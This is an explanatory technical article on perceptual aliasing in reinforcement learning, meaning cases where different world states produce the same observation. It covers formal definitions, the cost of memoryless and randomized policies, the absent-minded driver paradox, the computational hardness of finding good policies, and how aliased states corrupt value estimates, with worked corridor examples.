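# Perceptual aliasing: what agents learn to do when different situations look the same

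## What is perceptual aliasing, and when does it matter?

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different situations give an agent the same observation. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a web browser. If it chooses actions based only on its current observation, it must behave the same way in all the situations that look alike, even if they call for different actions. The subject developed within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Whitehead and Ballard named the problem in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991).

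Suppose a delivery robot stops at a hallway junction in an office building where another junction has the same doors, carpet and lighting. To reach its charging dock, the robot should turn left at one junction and right at the other. The camera image is identical in both places, so no analysis of the image will settle which way to go. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a similar robot that also sometimes overshoots a turn, and to which a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. A robot that maps its latest observation straight to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach".

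### States, observations and rewards

A world state is the full situation of the environment at one moment, whether or not the agent can perceive it. For the robot, it includes the floor, the junction where the robot stands and the position of the dock. An observation is what the agent's sensors provide at that moment, in this case a camera image.

When nothing is hidden from the agent, researchers describe its problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state and the next reward depend only on the present state and the action, so that knowledge of the earlier past would not improve a prediction. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps this structure and puts a sensor between the world and the agent. In the formulation of Kaelbling and colleagues it has six parts:

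- S, the set of world states;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward, a single number, that the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

Two world states are aliased when the observation function O gives both the same observation. With a noisy sensor, aliasing is a matter of degree, since two states may share some likely observations but not others.

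A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In an MDP it can be a simple table from states to actions. In a POMDP the agent never receives the state, so its policy has to work either from the current observation alone, which makes it a memoryless policy, or from the history of observations and actions so far. (A common summary of the history is the belief state, the probability of each world state given that history.)

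The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now has the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weighting keeps the total finite over an endless run. It also has a second reading: the discounted total equals the plain total that one would expect if every step carried a probability of 1 − γ that the run ended there. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted total from that state onwards, and it obeys a recursive equation:

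V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is thus its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next. V\*(s) stands for the value under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action a now and following the best policy from then on.

### A corridor with two identical places

An example from Whitehead and Ballard's article is small enough to work out by hand. A corridor has seven places in a row, s0 to s6, and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and every move succeeds. Entering the goal brings a reward of 5000 and ends the trial, while all other moves bring nothing. The discount factor is 0.8. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so the value of a place depends only on its distance d from the goal, counted in steps:

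V\*(s) = 5000 × 0.8^(d − 1).

The exponent is d − 1 because a reward for the next move counts in full. Each place has its own observation, except that s2 and s5 look identical. In the table, letters stand for observations, and X is the observation that s2 and s5 share.

| Place | Observation | Steps to the goal | Best action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | A | 7 | right | 1311 |
| s1 | B | 6 | right | 1638 |
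| s2 | X | 5 | right | 2048 |
| s3 | C | 4 | right | 2560 |
| s4 | D | 3 | right | 3200 |
| s5 | X | 2 | right | 4000 |
| s6 | E | 1 | right | 5000 |

The places s2 and s5 look the same and need the same action, although s5 is worth almost twice as much as s2. Stepping left at either place adds two moves, one out and one back, which multiplies the value by 0.8², or 0.64. This reduces the value from 2048 to 1311 at s2 and from 4000 to 2560 at s5. An agent that observes X can therefore move right with confidence, even if it doesn't know which of the two places it is in.

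However, it cannot predict the result. On the best route from s0, the observations are A, B, X, C, D, X, E, so moving right from X leads to C the first time and E the second. The sequence of observations is not Markov, even though the corridor is, because the effect of moving right at X depends on information that X does not include.

### Competing definitions

Researchers agree on the basic idea of perceptual aliasing but disagree about which cases count. Whitehead and Ballard define it as a many-to-many mapping between states of the world and the agent's internal states, with no condition about actions. One internal state can represent several world states, and one world state can produce different internal states depending on where the agent has pointed its sensors.

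Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, added such a condition, saying that aliasing occurs when situations that immediate perception cannot distinguish require different responses. His example is a robot that sees only forward, but whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. Spaan and Vlassis (2005), in *Perseus*, likewise reserve the term for parts of the environment that appear similar but call for different actions. Usage has never settled, however. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, treat "perceptual aliasing", "hidden state" and "incomplete perception" as names for the same problem.

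A robot that learns from recorded demonstrations may have no reward function to judge its actions, so the recordings serve as the standard. In *UniMem*, a work on memory for robot control, Osterberg, Wang and Schwager (2026) say that aliasing occurs when two steps i and j of a demonstration set have near-identical observations, o_i ≈ o_j, but require different actions, a_i ≠ a_j, because of what happened earlier in the task. Their simplest example is an arm that moves forward and then back along the same path. Halfway along, the camera image and joint readings are the same in both directions, but the recorded actions are opposite.

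This version differs from Chrisman's in two ways. It is relative to a set of recordings, so two look-alike places don't count if the demonstrator only visited one of them, even though the robot may later reach the other. It also requires only that situations look nearly the same, rather than identical. *IntentVLA* (2026) measures this similarity on AliasBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous robot tasks that it introduces. A vision-language model, a network that processes images together with text, turned each camera frame into a list of numbers. For each frame from the ambiguous stretch of a task, the check found the five most similar frames and counted how many came from episodes in which the robot's next intent was different. The average was 49.7 percent, and 51.3 percent with a second network. If two intents were equally common, picking frames at random would give about 50 percent. These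 results establish that the frames are ambiguous, but they don't measure any robot's success rate.

Aliasing can also be defined by the consequences of actions, without reference to which actions are correct. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) concerns models that predict what a computer screen will show after a click or a keystroke. It defines "state aliasing" as the case in which two histories end in the same visible screen, but at least one action available in both leads to different outcomes. For example, a document looks the same on the screen whatever the clipboard holds, but the clipboard determines what text a paste command inserts.

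Whether the corridor is a case of aliasing depends on the definition. It is one by Whitehead and Ballard's criterion, because two places share one internal state. It is not one by Chrisman's, because both places require a move to the right. Recordings of an agent that always moves right would also contain no aliasing in the sense of Osterberg and colleagues. By the criterion of different outcomes, the corridor is a case of aliasing, because the same move leads from X to C or to E.

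Chrisman's wording fits an agent that has finished learning its policy and only has to act well, but it leaves out agents that are still learning. Whitehead and Ballard found that confusing s2 with s5 is enough to drive a standard learner away from the best policy, even though the same action is best in both places. A broad definition is therefore safer, as long as we then check whether the aliasing does any harm in each case.

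### When aliasing is harmless

Perceptual aliasing often does no harm. Whitehead and Ballard call it potentially "a blessing or a curse", because a representation that ignores irrelevant variation turns an enormous problem into a small one. Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that decision makers that treat groups of states as indistinguishable usually find solutions faster.

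Ignoring differences that don't affect reward can greatly reduce the number of internal states an agent needs. In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum trained a simulated driver to weave through traffic on a four-lane highway. The simulation had over 21,000 world states, and the driver's sensors could deliver over 2,500 different readings. McCallum's algorithm, U-Tree, began with a single internal state and split it only where a statistical test showed that the split would help to predict reward. It could ignore the colour of the truck ahead, for example, because no reward depended on it. U-Tree finished with 143 internal states, some of them defined by recent readings as well as the current one. A fixed memory of the last three readings would have required 2,500³ internal states, or about 15.6 billion. The trained driver outperformed a policy that an expert had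 spent two hours writing by hand.

*Global Coherence* (2026), a work on teams of cooperating agents, gives the condition under which merging world states is safe for a policy that assigns one action to each observation. Such a policy can be valid in every world state exactly when, for every observation, all the states that produce it share at least one valid action. If a valid policy exists, the action it assigns to an observation must be valid in every state that produces that observation, so those states share at least that action. Conversely, if the states that produce each observation share a valid action, assigning a shared action to each observation gives a valid policy.

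The two hallway junctions fail this condition if the valid actions are "left" at one and "right" at the other. They meet it if waiting for help counts as valid at both, because the theorem requires only one valid action in common, which can be a cautious one. The corridor meets it even if waiting for help doesn't count as valid.

"Valid" can also mean "optimal", in which case states can share an observation only if at least one action is optimal in all of them. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) assigns each state an "optimal signature", the set of actions that some optimal policy takes there. One worked example has three groups of states, with the signatures {right, down}, {down} and {right}. The {right, down} states can share an observation with the {down} states, because moving down is optimal in both groups, or with the {right} states, because moving right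 is. All three groups cannot share one observation, even though the {right, down} states overlap with each of the other two, because no single action is optimal in all three.

Whitehead and Ballard set a stricter test. They call an internal state consistent if a single action is optimal in every world state it covers and has the same optimal value Q\* in all of them. Either requirement can fail while the other holds. If the charging dock lies ten metres to the left of one junction and ten metres to the right of the other, the optimal values are equal but the optimal actions differ. In the corridor, the optimal action is the same but its value varies. Q\*(s2, right) is 2048 and Q\*(s5, right) is 4000, so X is inconsistent. Now suppose there is a second corridor with the same length and reward but blue walls, and a sensor that ignores colour gives the same reading in both corridors at each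 distance from the goal. Merging these states meets both requirements, so the agent loses nothing by it.

The requirement of equal values matters to an agent that learns by comparing the estimated values of neighbouring states, because its single estimate for X will be some mixture of 2048 and 4000, too high for s2 and too low for s5. The requirement looks excessive when the policy is fixed. But exact equality is rare outside small examples. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) observe that merging only identical situations doesn't help in an environment where no two are exactly alike, and they study merging nearly identical ones instead.

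All of these tests are relative to a stated objective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose between safe actions. If the reward function omits a hazard, the tests will classify a merger that hides the hazard as harmless.

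### Three places where the difference can disappear

An agent can miss the difference between two situations because its sensors don't detect it, because its attention is directed elsewhere, or because its internal processing discards the difference after the sensors have captured it.

Chrisman's forward-looking robot is limited by its sensor. The current image contains no information about the charger behind the robot, so better image processing would not help. Spaan and Vlassis distinguish two kinds of sensor limitations. A sensor that covers only part of the environment can give the same reading in several states. A noisy sensor can also give different readings in the same state.

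An agent can also confuse situations that its sensors could tell apart if its attention is too narrow. Whitehead and Ballard built a program that rearranges piles of coloured blocks and perceives them through two "markers", pointers that each rest on one object at a time. The program receives 20 bits of input, most of them about the two marked objects, and perceives almost nothing about the rest of the pile. Two different piles yield the same 20 bits if the markers rest on similar blocks, and a single pile yields different bits when a marker moves, which is why they define perceptual aliasing as a many-to-many mapping. McCallum's driver is similarly limited because it looks along one lane at a time. In both cases the agent could find the missing fact by looking once or twice more, but it has difficulty knowing that it should.

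Limited context can also cause perceptual aliasing. Many vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into motor commands, receive only the current frame. For the arm that moves forward and back, earlier frames would have shown its direction, but the designers did not pass them to the network.

The remaining source is the agent's own processing, which can turn different observations into identical input for the component that chooses the action. Whitehead and Ballard cite an early case from Grefenstette's 1988 work on classifier systems, which are programs that learn a set of if-then rules. The rules were deliberately general, so that one rule could match many world states, and each rule had a single strength score averaged over all of them. This averaging kept the system from learning the best strategy, just as limited perception would have.

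Neural networks merge situations less visibly. A learned world model compresses past observations into an internal vector and predicts the future from that vector. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the vector has lost the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A better camera would not help if the loss happens in the compression, so it is worth finding the source of an error before trying to repair it. The measurement on AliasBench does not fully settle whether the aliasing comes from the frames or from their encoding, because it compared frames only after a network had encoded them. However, two different networks agreed, so a quirk of one encoder is an unlikely explanation.

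Some systems are designed to compress what they observe. MuZero, a program that plans its moves with a learned model, predicts rewards, values and good actions without reconstructing its observations. Such training does little to separate two situations that lead to the same rewards and the same choices. McCallum's 143 states are economical in the same way. This compression could also remove an obstacle from the agent's internal state if the obstacle never affected the reward in training.

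## What is the best an agent without memory can do?

In the corridor, an agent without memory can do as well as one with memory by always moving right. This is no longer true if the goal is at s3, between the two look-alike places, because the agent should then step right at s2 and left at s5. If it always steps right at X, it reaches the goal from s2, but from s5 it steps to s6, comes back to s5 and repeats this forever. If it always steps left at X, it gets stuck in the same way between s1 and s2.

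Every deterministic memoryless policy therefore fails from some starting place, but a randomized one does not. Let p be the probability of stepping right at X. From s2, each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure adds two moves, one out and one back, so the agent needs 2/p − 1 moves on average. From s5 it needs 2/(1 − p). With a fair coin these averages are 3 and 4, compared with 1 and 2 for an agent that knows where it is. The fair coin thus adds only two moves on average and keeps the agent from looping forever.

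The best p depends on how often each place comes up. If the agent starts at s2 twice as often as at s5, the average is lowest at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. In their survey of reinforcement learning, Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is looking for a printer and may be in either of two halls that look alike. Any deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average, and the best randomized one goes east with the same probability, 2 − √2.

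### Two states and one observation

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes an even smaller problem that shows how much reward an agent can lose because of aliasing. Its two states give the same observation, and the agent has two actions, A and B. Action A is right in state 1 and B is right in state 2. The right action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is.

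An agent that sees the state earns reward R at every step. With discount factor γ, its return (discounted total reward) is R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

A deterministic memoryless agent has to repeat one action forever. If it always chooses A and starts in state 1, it earns R once and moves to state 2. A is the wrong action there and keeps it in state 2, so it loses R at every later step. Its return is R − γR/(1 − γ). Starting in state 2 is worse, because the agent then loses R at every step.

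An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step chooses the right action half the time in either state, so its expected reward at each step and its expected return are both 0. If the two starting states are equally likely, an agent that chooses A with a fixed probability p has an expected return of −γR(2p − 1)²/(1 − γ), which is 0 when p = 1/2 and negative for any other p.

The agent could also alternate between A and B. If the first action is right, the agent changes state, and every later action is right too. If the first action is wrong, the agent stays in the same state, so the second action and all later ones are right. The worst return is therefore −R + γR/(1 − γ).

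| Policy | Return | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right action in each state (needs to see the state) | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternate A and B, worse start | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same action, better start | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 2γR/(1 − γ), or 18 in this case. Singh and colleagues conclude that the loss from confusing just two states can be arbitrarily large, because R can be. This claim is weak on its own, since multiplying all rewards by a thousand multiplies the loss in any problem by a thousand. The average reward per step is more informative. The informed agent averages R, the highest possible in this problem, while the deterministic memoryless agent ends up averaging −R, the lowest.

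Flipping a coin raises the average reward to 0, so randomizing can beat every deterministic memoryless rule, although it still leaves the agent far behind an informed one. Alternating between the actions falls short of the informed policy by at most 2R in total, however long the run is. But alternation isn't memoryless, because it needs one bit of memory to record the agent's last action or whether the number of steps so far is odd or even.

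### Best for which observation?

In an MDP, one policy maximizes the value of every state at once, so "the best policy" has a clear meaning. Under aliasing, there may be no such policy. In the two-state problem with γ = 0.9, an agent that always starts in state 1 does best by choosing A with probability 0.53, while one that always starts in state 2 does best by choosing B with probability 0.53. The gain over choosing each action with equal probability is only about 0.03 when R = 1, but no single policy achieves it from both starting states.

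The conflict between observations can be much larger. Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as the average value of the states behind it, weighted by how often the agent is in each state when it receives that observation. For example, an agent might reach a fork that it can recognize, where turning left gives a reward of 100 and leads to a room with a reward of −100. Turning right gives −100 and leads to a room with a reward of 100. The two rooms look identical, and after either one the agent takes one step with no reward and returns to the fork. With γ = 0.9, always turning left gives the fork a value of about 37, because the gain comes before the discounted loss. But the agent then sees the room only when it is about to lose 100, so the room has a value of about −70. Always turning right reverses both signs. Singh and colleagues use a similar four-state loop to prove that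 there may be no policy that maximizes the value of every observation. Changing the policy changes both the values of the states and how often each state lies behind an observation, so it can raise one observation's value while lowering another's.

A designer therefore has to choose a single measure of performance. One option is to weight the value of each observation by the probability of starting there, but Singh and colleagues object that this gives the start too much importance in a run that never ends. They recommend the average reward per step, which doesn't depend on the start if the agent can get from every state to every other. They also show that weighting the discounted value of each observation by how often it occurs gives the average reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so the same policy maximizes both whatever the value of γ. For a task with a fixed start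 and a definite end, the expected payoff from the start is still the natural measure.

### The absent-minded driver

The same ambiguity appears in an economics puzzle from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that he cannot tell apart, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the puzzle doesn't depend on forgetting, since a driver could have a perfect picture of each junction in his mind and still fail to infer that he has reached the seventeenth.

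A plan to exit whenever he reaches a junction gives him 0, and a plan always to drive on gives him 1. Now let him drive on with probability p at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each junction, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Flipping a fair coin at each junction gives 1.25.

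The driver must make a fresh random choice at each junction. Tossing a coin once in the bar, to choose between always exiting and always driving on, would only average the payoffs 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with the general result that randomizing can beat every deterministic rule only if the decision maker can face indistinguishable situations more than once in a single run. If each observation comes up at most once, the expected payoff changes linearly with each action probability, so it reaches its maximum when that probability is 0 or 1. With repetition, the payoff can include products such as p(1 − p), so it can peak somewhere between 0 and 1. The corridor with the moved goal and the two-state problem both have this repetition.

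The dispute concerns what the driver should do when he arrives at a junction and thinks again. If he follows the best plan, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times out of three, so three fifths of his junction stops are at the first. He therefore believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first junction. If he can now choose a new p for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff is

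0.6 × [4p(1 − p) + p²] + 0.4 × [4(1 − p) + p].

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while sticking to 2/3 gives 1.6. So he seems to have a reason to abandon his plan. Yet he has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because two sensible principles conflict: keeping a plan unless information or preferences change, and maximizing expected payoff given current beliefs. Acting on the revision would also lower his average payoff to 1, because he would drive on with probability 1/3 at every junction.

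In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) review the replies and describe a related oddity that Grove and Halpern noticed. The trip is worth 4/3 when the driver is in the bar but seems to be worth 1.6 when he is at a junction, so he would then refuse a buyout that he had thought fair in the bar. Of nine typical trips, three end at the first exit, two end at home and four end at the motel, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 each. But the nine trips contain fifteen junction stops, because six of them reach both junctions. An average over stops counts those six better trips twice, which gives 24/15, or 1.6. Dividing each trip's weight by its number of stops brings the figure back to 4/3.

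Most of the replies deny that a driver at one junction can decide for both. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but don't conflict. In their view, the driver controls only his present action and must take his behaviour at the other junction as given. If he drives on there with probability 2/3, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and driving on is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. They repeat in a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, that the best decision at the planning stage is also best at the moment of action.

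Other replies reach the same answer in different ways. Gilboa treats the driver as two separate agents who don't know which of them will act first, and the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is to drive on with probability 2/3. Halpern lets the driver reconsider only on his first arrival at a junction, so his belief that he is at the first junction is 1 instead of 0.6, and the best probability of driving on is again 2/3. Battigalli argues that the driver can't give himself new instructions for a junction that his original plan would reach anyway.

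Lipman describes another assumption, in which the driver supposes he will repeat his current decision at any later junction. The only policy he would then keep after reconsidering it is to drive on with probability 4/9, which averages 32/27, or about 1.19, less than 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that each assumption resolves the puzzle but see no compelling reason to prefer one. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a one-time event when he will face identical circumstances at the next junction.

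Much of this dispute is irrelevant to a machine with a memoryless policy, because its designer fixes the probability for each observation before the run, and the same probability applies whenever that observation occurs. No fixed probability gives an average payoff above 4/3 over many trips, and none of the replies contains an objection to this. The dispute matters for an agent that recomputes its policy during a run, because it could switch to a worse one.

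### How large the loss is in less artificial tasks

Singh and colleagues designed the two-state problem to make aliasing as harmful as possible, but in ordinary navigation the loss can be slight. Sutton's grid world, a standard test, is a board of 9 by 6 squares with some obstacles and a goal in the top right corner. An agent that senses only the eight squares around it cannot tell many places apart. Crook and Hayes (2003), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, describe one observation that occurs at three squares. The agent should go north from the first and south from the second, and both directions are equally good from the third. A deterministic memoryless policy has to pick one direction for all three, and the best such policy picks north.

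The error costs very little. Adding up the steps to the goal from each of the 46 possible starting squares, an agent that knows its position needs 404. Littman showed in 1994 that the best memoryless policy needs 416, which is 3 percent more, or about a quarter of a step per start. Going the wrong way at one square only sends the agent on a slightly longer route, because the squares it reaches next look different and lead it onwards. In the corridor with the moved goal, by contrast, the next place sends the agent straight back. (Whether a learning program finds the 416-step policy is a separate matter.)

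Other tasks fall between these extremes. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a small grid with eleven states, designed by Parr and Russell. The agent senses only whether there are walls to its east and west and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty square. Its moves sometimes slip sideways. The best deterministic memoryless policy earned an average reward of 0.024 per step, and a randomized policy that their program learned earned 0.047. Parr and Russell's own program, which used memory, reached 0.12. Randomizing nearly doubled the reward but closed only about a quarter of the gap to the agent with memory, and the optimum may be higher than 0.12.

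In another of their tests, the program assigned incoming jobs to three servers. It saw the type of the next job but not the lengths of the queues, so every combination of queues looked the same. Each server was fastest at one type of job, and the best deterministic rule sent every job to the specialist in its type. That rule placed 87 percent of jobs and dropped the rest, while the learned policy placed 95 percent. Half of all jobs were of the first type, which overloaded their specialist, so the program sent about a quarter of them, chosen at random, to the server whose own type was rarest. This random split partly made up for not seeing the queues. Williams and Singh report single runs but state that repeated runs gave similar results.

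When states look the same, an agent may do better with an action that is right in none of them than by randomizing between the actions that are right in each. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for the correct turn at a junction, loses 100 for the wrong one because it leads to a staircase, and loses 1 for waiting until someone helps. If the two junctions are equally likely, a coin toss gives −45 on average and waiting gives −1. A robot that knew which junction it was at would never wait. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) makes the general point that an agent that cannot tell states apart must sometimes choose inferior actions to limit the risk of a catastrophe. Watching what an informed expert does in each state therefore won't always reveal the best memoryless policy.

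### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

Sutton's grid has 30 different observations and four actions, so there are 4³⁰ deterministic memoryless policies, or about a billion billion. An MDP with 30 states and four actions has just as many, but a program doesn't have to search through them all because it can improve the action in one state without making any other state worse. With aliasing, a change that helps in one state can make another worse.

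Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. A method that always did it quickly could also quickly solve a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. In one of these puzzles, we are given a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. We can turn this puzzle into a task for an agent. Each round starts with a randomly chosen clause. The agent sees the names of the clause's three variables, one at a time, and answers "true" or "false" to each. It earns 1 if any answer satisfies the clause.

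An agent that saw the whole clause would earn 1 every time. A memoryless agent sees only "x", which may come from any clause that contains x, so a deterministic policy must give x the same answer everywhere. Each such policy therefore assigns true or false to every variable, and its expected reward is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Finding the best policy would show whether any assignment satisfies every clause. Randomizing doesn't make the task easier, because no variable comes up twice in a run, and so by Isbell's result some deterministic policy is as good as any randomized one.

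The difficulty remains even if the agent receives no useful observations. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, study "blind" agents, which draw every action from one fixed set of probabilities. The best deterministic blind policy is easy to find by trying each action in turn. To show that finding the best randomized policy is NP-hard, they take a network of points, with some pairs linked, and give the agent one action for each point, which moves it there. The agent is penalized whenever it chooses the point it is already on or a point linked to that one. It does best by spreading its choices evenly over the largest possible set of points with no links between them. If that set has k points, the agent is penalized on a fraction 1/k of its moves in the long run. Finding the largest unlinked set is a standard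 NP-hard problem, so finding the best probabilities is at least as hard.

Exact answers are also harder to find because the best probabilities can involve square roots, as in 2 − √2, even when every number in the problem is whole. Vlassis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a blind randomized policy can meet a given performance target is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots stays below a given whole number. For decades, computer scientists have been unable to determine exactly how hard that square-root question is.

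These results concern the worst case. Littman found the 416-step policy with a search method that discards groups of policies once it can show that none of them beats the best found so far. For randomized policies, researchers usually settle for gradual improvement. The program that Williams and Singh tested is a variant of the method in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan. It runs the current policy, averages the rewards that follow each action at each observation, and slightly raises the probability of the actions that did better than average. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that a small enough change of this kind raises the average reward. The method stops when no such change helps, which guarantees only a local maximum, so a quite different policy may be better. On the two-state problem, Williams and Singh started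 their program with probabilities of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and it settled near 0.5 for each.

### How much randomness is needed

The search becomes smaller if most observations need no randomness. Montúfar and colleagues prove that the amount of aliasing limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. Call an observation ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. With u ambiguous observations and n actions, there is always an optimal memoryless policy with at most u(n − 1) nonzero action probabilities beyond the one per observation that a deterministic policy has. An agent would have the same amount of freedom if it could randomize without restriction at each ambiguous observation and had to fix one action everywhere else.

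The bound holds for every reward function, for both discounted and average reward. It cannot be lowered in general, because in some problems every optimal memoryless policy needs this much randomness. When no observations are ambiguous, the bound is zero, which matches the classical result that an MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Some problems need less randomness than the bound allows. For example, the original corridor has one ambiguous observation and two actions, so the bound allows one extra probability, but the best policy needs none.

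Montúfar and colleagues tested the idea on a maze in which two cells look the same, but the agent should go east from one and west from the other. As in the corridor with the moved goal, every deterministic memoryless policy gets stuck in a loop. The maze has ten observations and four actions, so a general randomized policy has 30 free probabilities. Only two of the observations are ambiguous, and the policy needs to randomize only at those, which takes 2 × 3 = 6 probabilities. They trained five families of policies, with between 2 and 30 adjustable parameters. The two smallest families were too simple to contain a good policy. Of the other three, the smallest, with 23 parameters, learned best. Montúfar and colleagues attribute this to its having less to explore and being less sensitive to noise in the estimated improvements.

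## What mistakes does an aliased agent make, and why are they systematic?

Even when a good memoryless policy exists, a learning agent may not find it. The best policy in the corridor is to move right everywhere, yet a standard learner that confuses s2 with s5 can end up walking back and forth between s2 and s3. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, Whitehead distinguished two kinds of damage, which Crook and Hayes take up in their study of grid worlds. Local impairment is a wrong action in an aliased state, where the agent must take the same action in several states and that action doesn't suit them all. Global impairment is the spread of false values from aliased states to other states, including states that the agent can identify.

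Better learning cannot remove local impairment, because the agent has one rule for states that need different actions. Global impairment comes from the way the agent learns, so a different learning method may reduce it. Both kinds of error are systematic because the agent repeats the same mistake whenever it returns to the same situation, and in a small world we can calculate the mistake in advance.

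### Compromise actions

Q-learning, the standard method that Whitehead and Ballard studied, keeps an estimate of the value of each action at each observation. If several states share an observation, the agent's experiences in all of them update the same estimate. Singh and colleagues prove that, if the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, the estimate converges to an average over the states, weighted by how often the agent was in each state when it took the action. The most common state therefore has the most weight, and the agent tends to choose the action that suits that state.

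What an aliased agent learns depends on the stakes as well as on how often it meets each situation. The delivery robot earns 10 for a correct turn, loses 100 for a wrong one and loses 1 for waiting. If a fraction w of its stops are at the junction where left is correct, always turning left earns 10w − 100(1 − w) on average, which beats waiting when w is above 0.9. With 95 percent of its training stops at that junction, turning left would average 4.5, so the robot would learn to do it and would head for the staircase every time it stopped at the other junction. With 80 percent, turning left would average −12, so the robot would learn to wait at both. Only the mix of training visits differs between the two cases. A robot that learned to turn left and then moved to a part of the building where the other junction is more common would turn the wrong way at most of its stops.

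The risk of a penalty can make a memoryless agent very cautious. In a task that Chrisman designed, a spacecraft carries supplies between two space stations. It earns a reward of 10 when it backs into the dock of the station it visited less recently and loses 3 when it hits a station while moving forward. Loch and Singh, in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (1998), checked all 243 deterministic memoryless policies. The best one never moves the spacecraft forward, because it might hit a station. This policy averages 1.02 per step, compared with about 1.8 for policies that use memory.

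A compromise between aliased states can also look absurd in one of them. In Parr and Russell's eleven-state grid, an agent following the best deterministic memoryless policy heads north in the top left corner and bumps into the wall. It escapes only because each move has a 10 percent chance of slipping east, so getting out takes about ten attempts on average.

But an odd action in a recognizable place isn't always a sign of false values. Loch and Singh point to a square in Sutton's grid that lies just left of the goal, behind an obstacle. The shortest route from there leads down, yet the best memoryless policy goes left. The square below looks the same as two others, and the policy compromises by going up in all three, so stepping down would only bring the agent back and the detour is correct.

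### How false values spread

Global impairment arises from bootstrapping. After each move, a one-step learner adjusts its estimate for the last observation towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next observation, without waiting for later rewards. This works well when every observation identifies a state, but under aliasing it passes errors in one observation's estimate back to the estimates for the observations before it.

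We can calculate the result for the corridor. Suppose the agent starts every trial at s0 and always moves right, so that half of its visits to X are at s2 and half at s5. With the same reward and discount factor as before, the estimates settle where

V(E) = 5000,

V(D) = 0.8 V(X),

V(C) = 0.8 V(D) = 0.64 V(X),

V(X) = ½ × 0.8 V(C) + ½ × 0.8 V(E) = 0.256 V(X) + 2000.

The last line gives V(X) = 2000/0.744, or about 2688. The table compares the estimates with the true values and with the averages of full returns, which are the discounted rewards that actually follow each visit. All these figures were calculated, not measured in experiments.

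| Place | Observation | True value | One-step estimate | Average of full returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | A | 1311 | 1720 | 1311 |
| s1 | B | 1638 | 2151 | 1638 |
| s2 | X | 2048 | 2688 | 3024 |
| s3 | C | 2560 | 1720 | 2560 |
| s4 | D | 3200 | 2151 | 3200 |
| s5 | X | 4000 | 2688 | 3024 |
| s6 | E | 5000 | 5000 | 5000 |

The agent confuses only two places, but this makes six of the seven one-step estimates wrong. It overvalues the places before s2 and undervalues those between s2 and s5, although it can recognize all of them.

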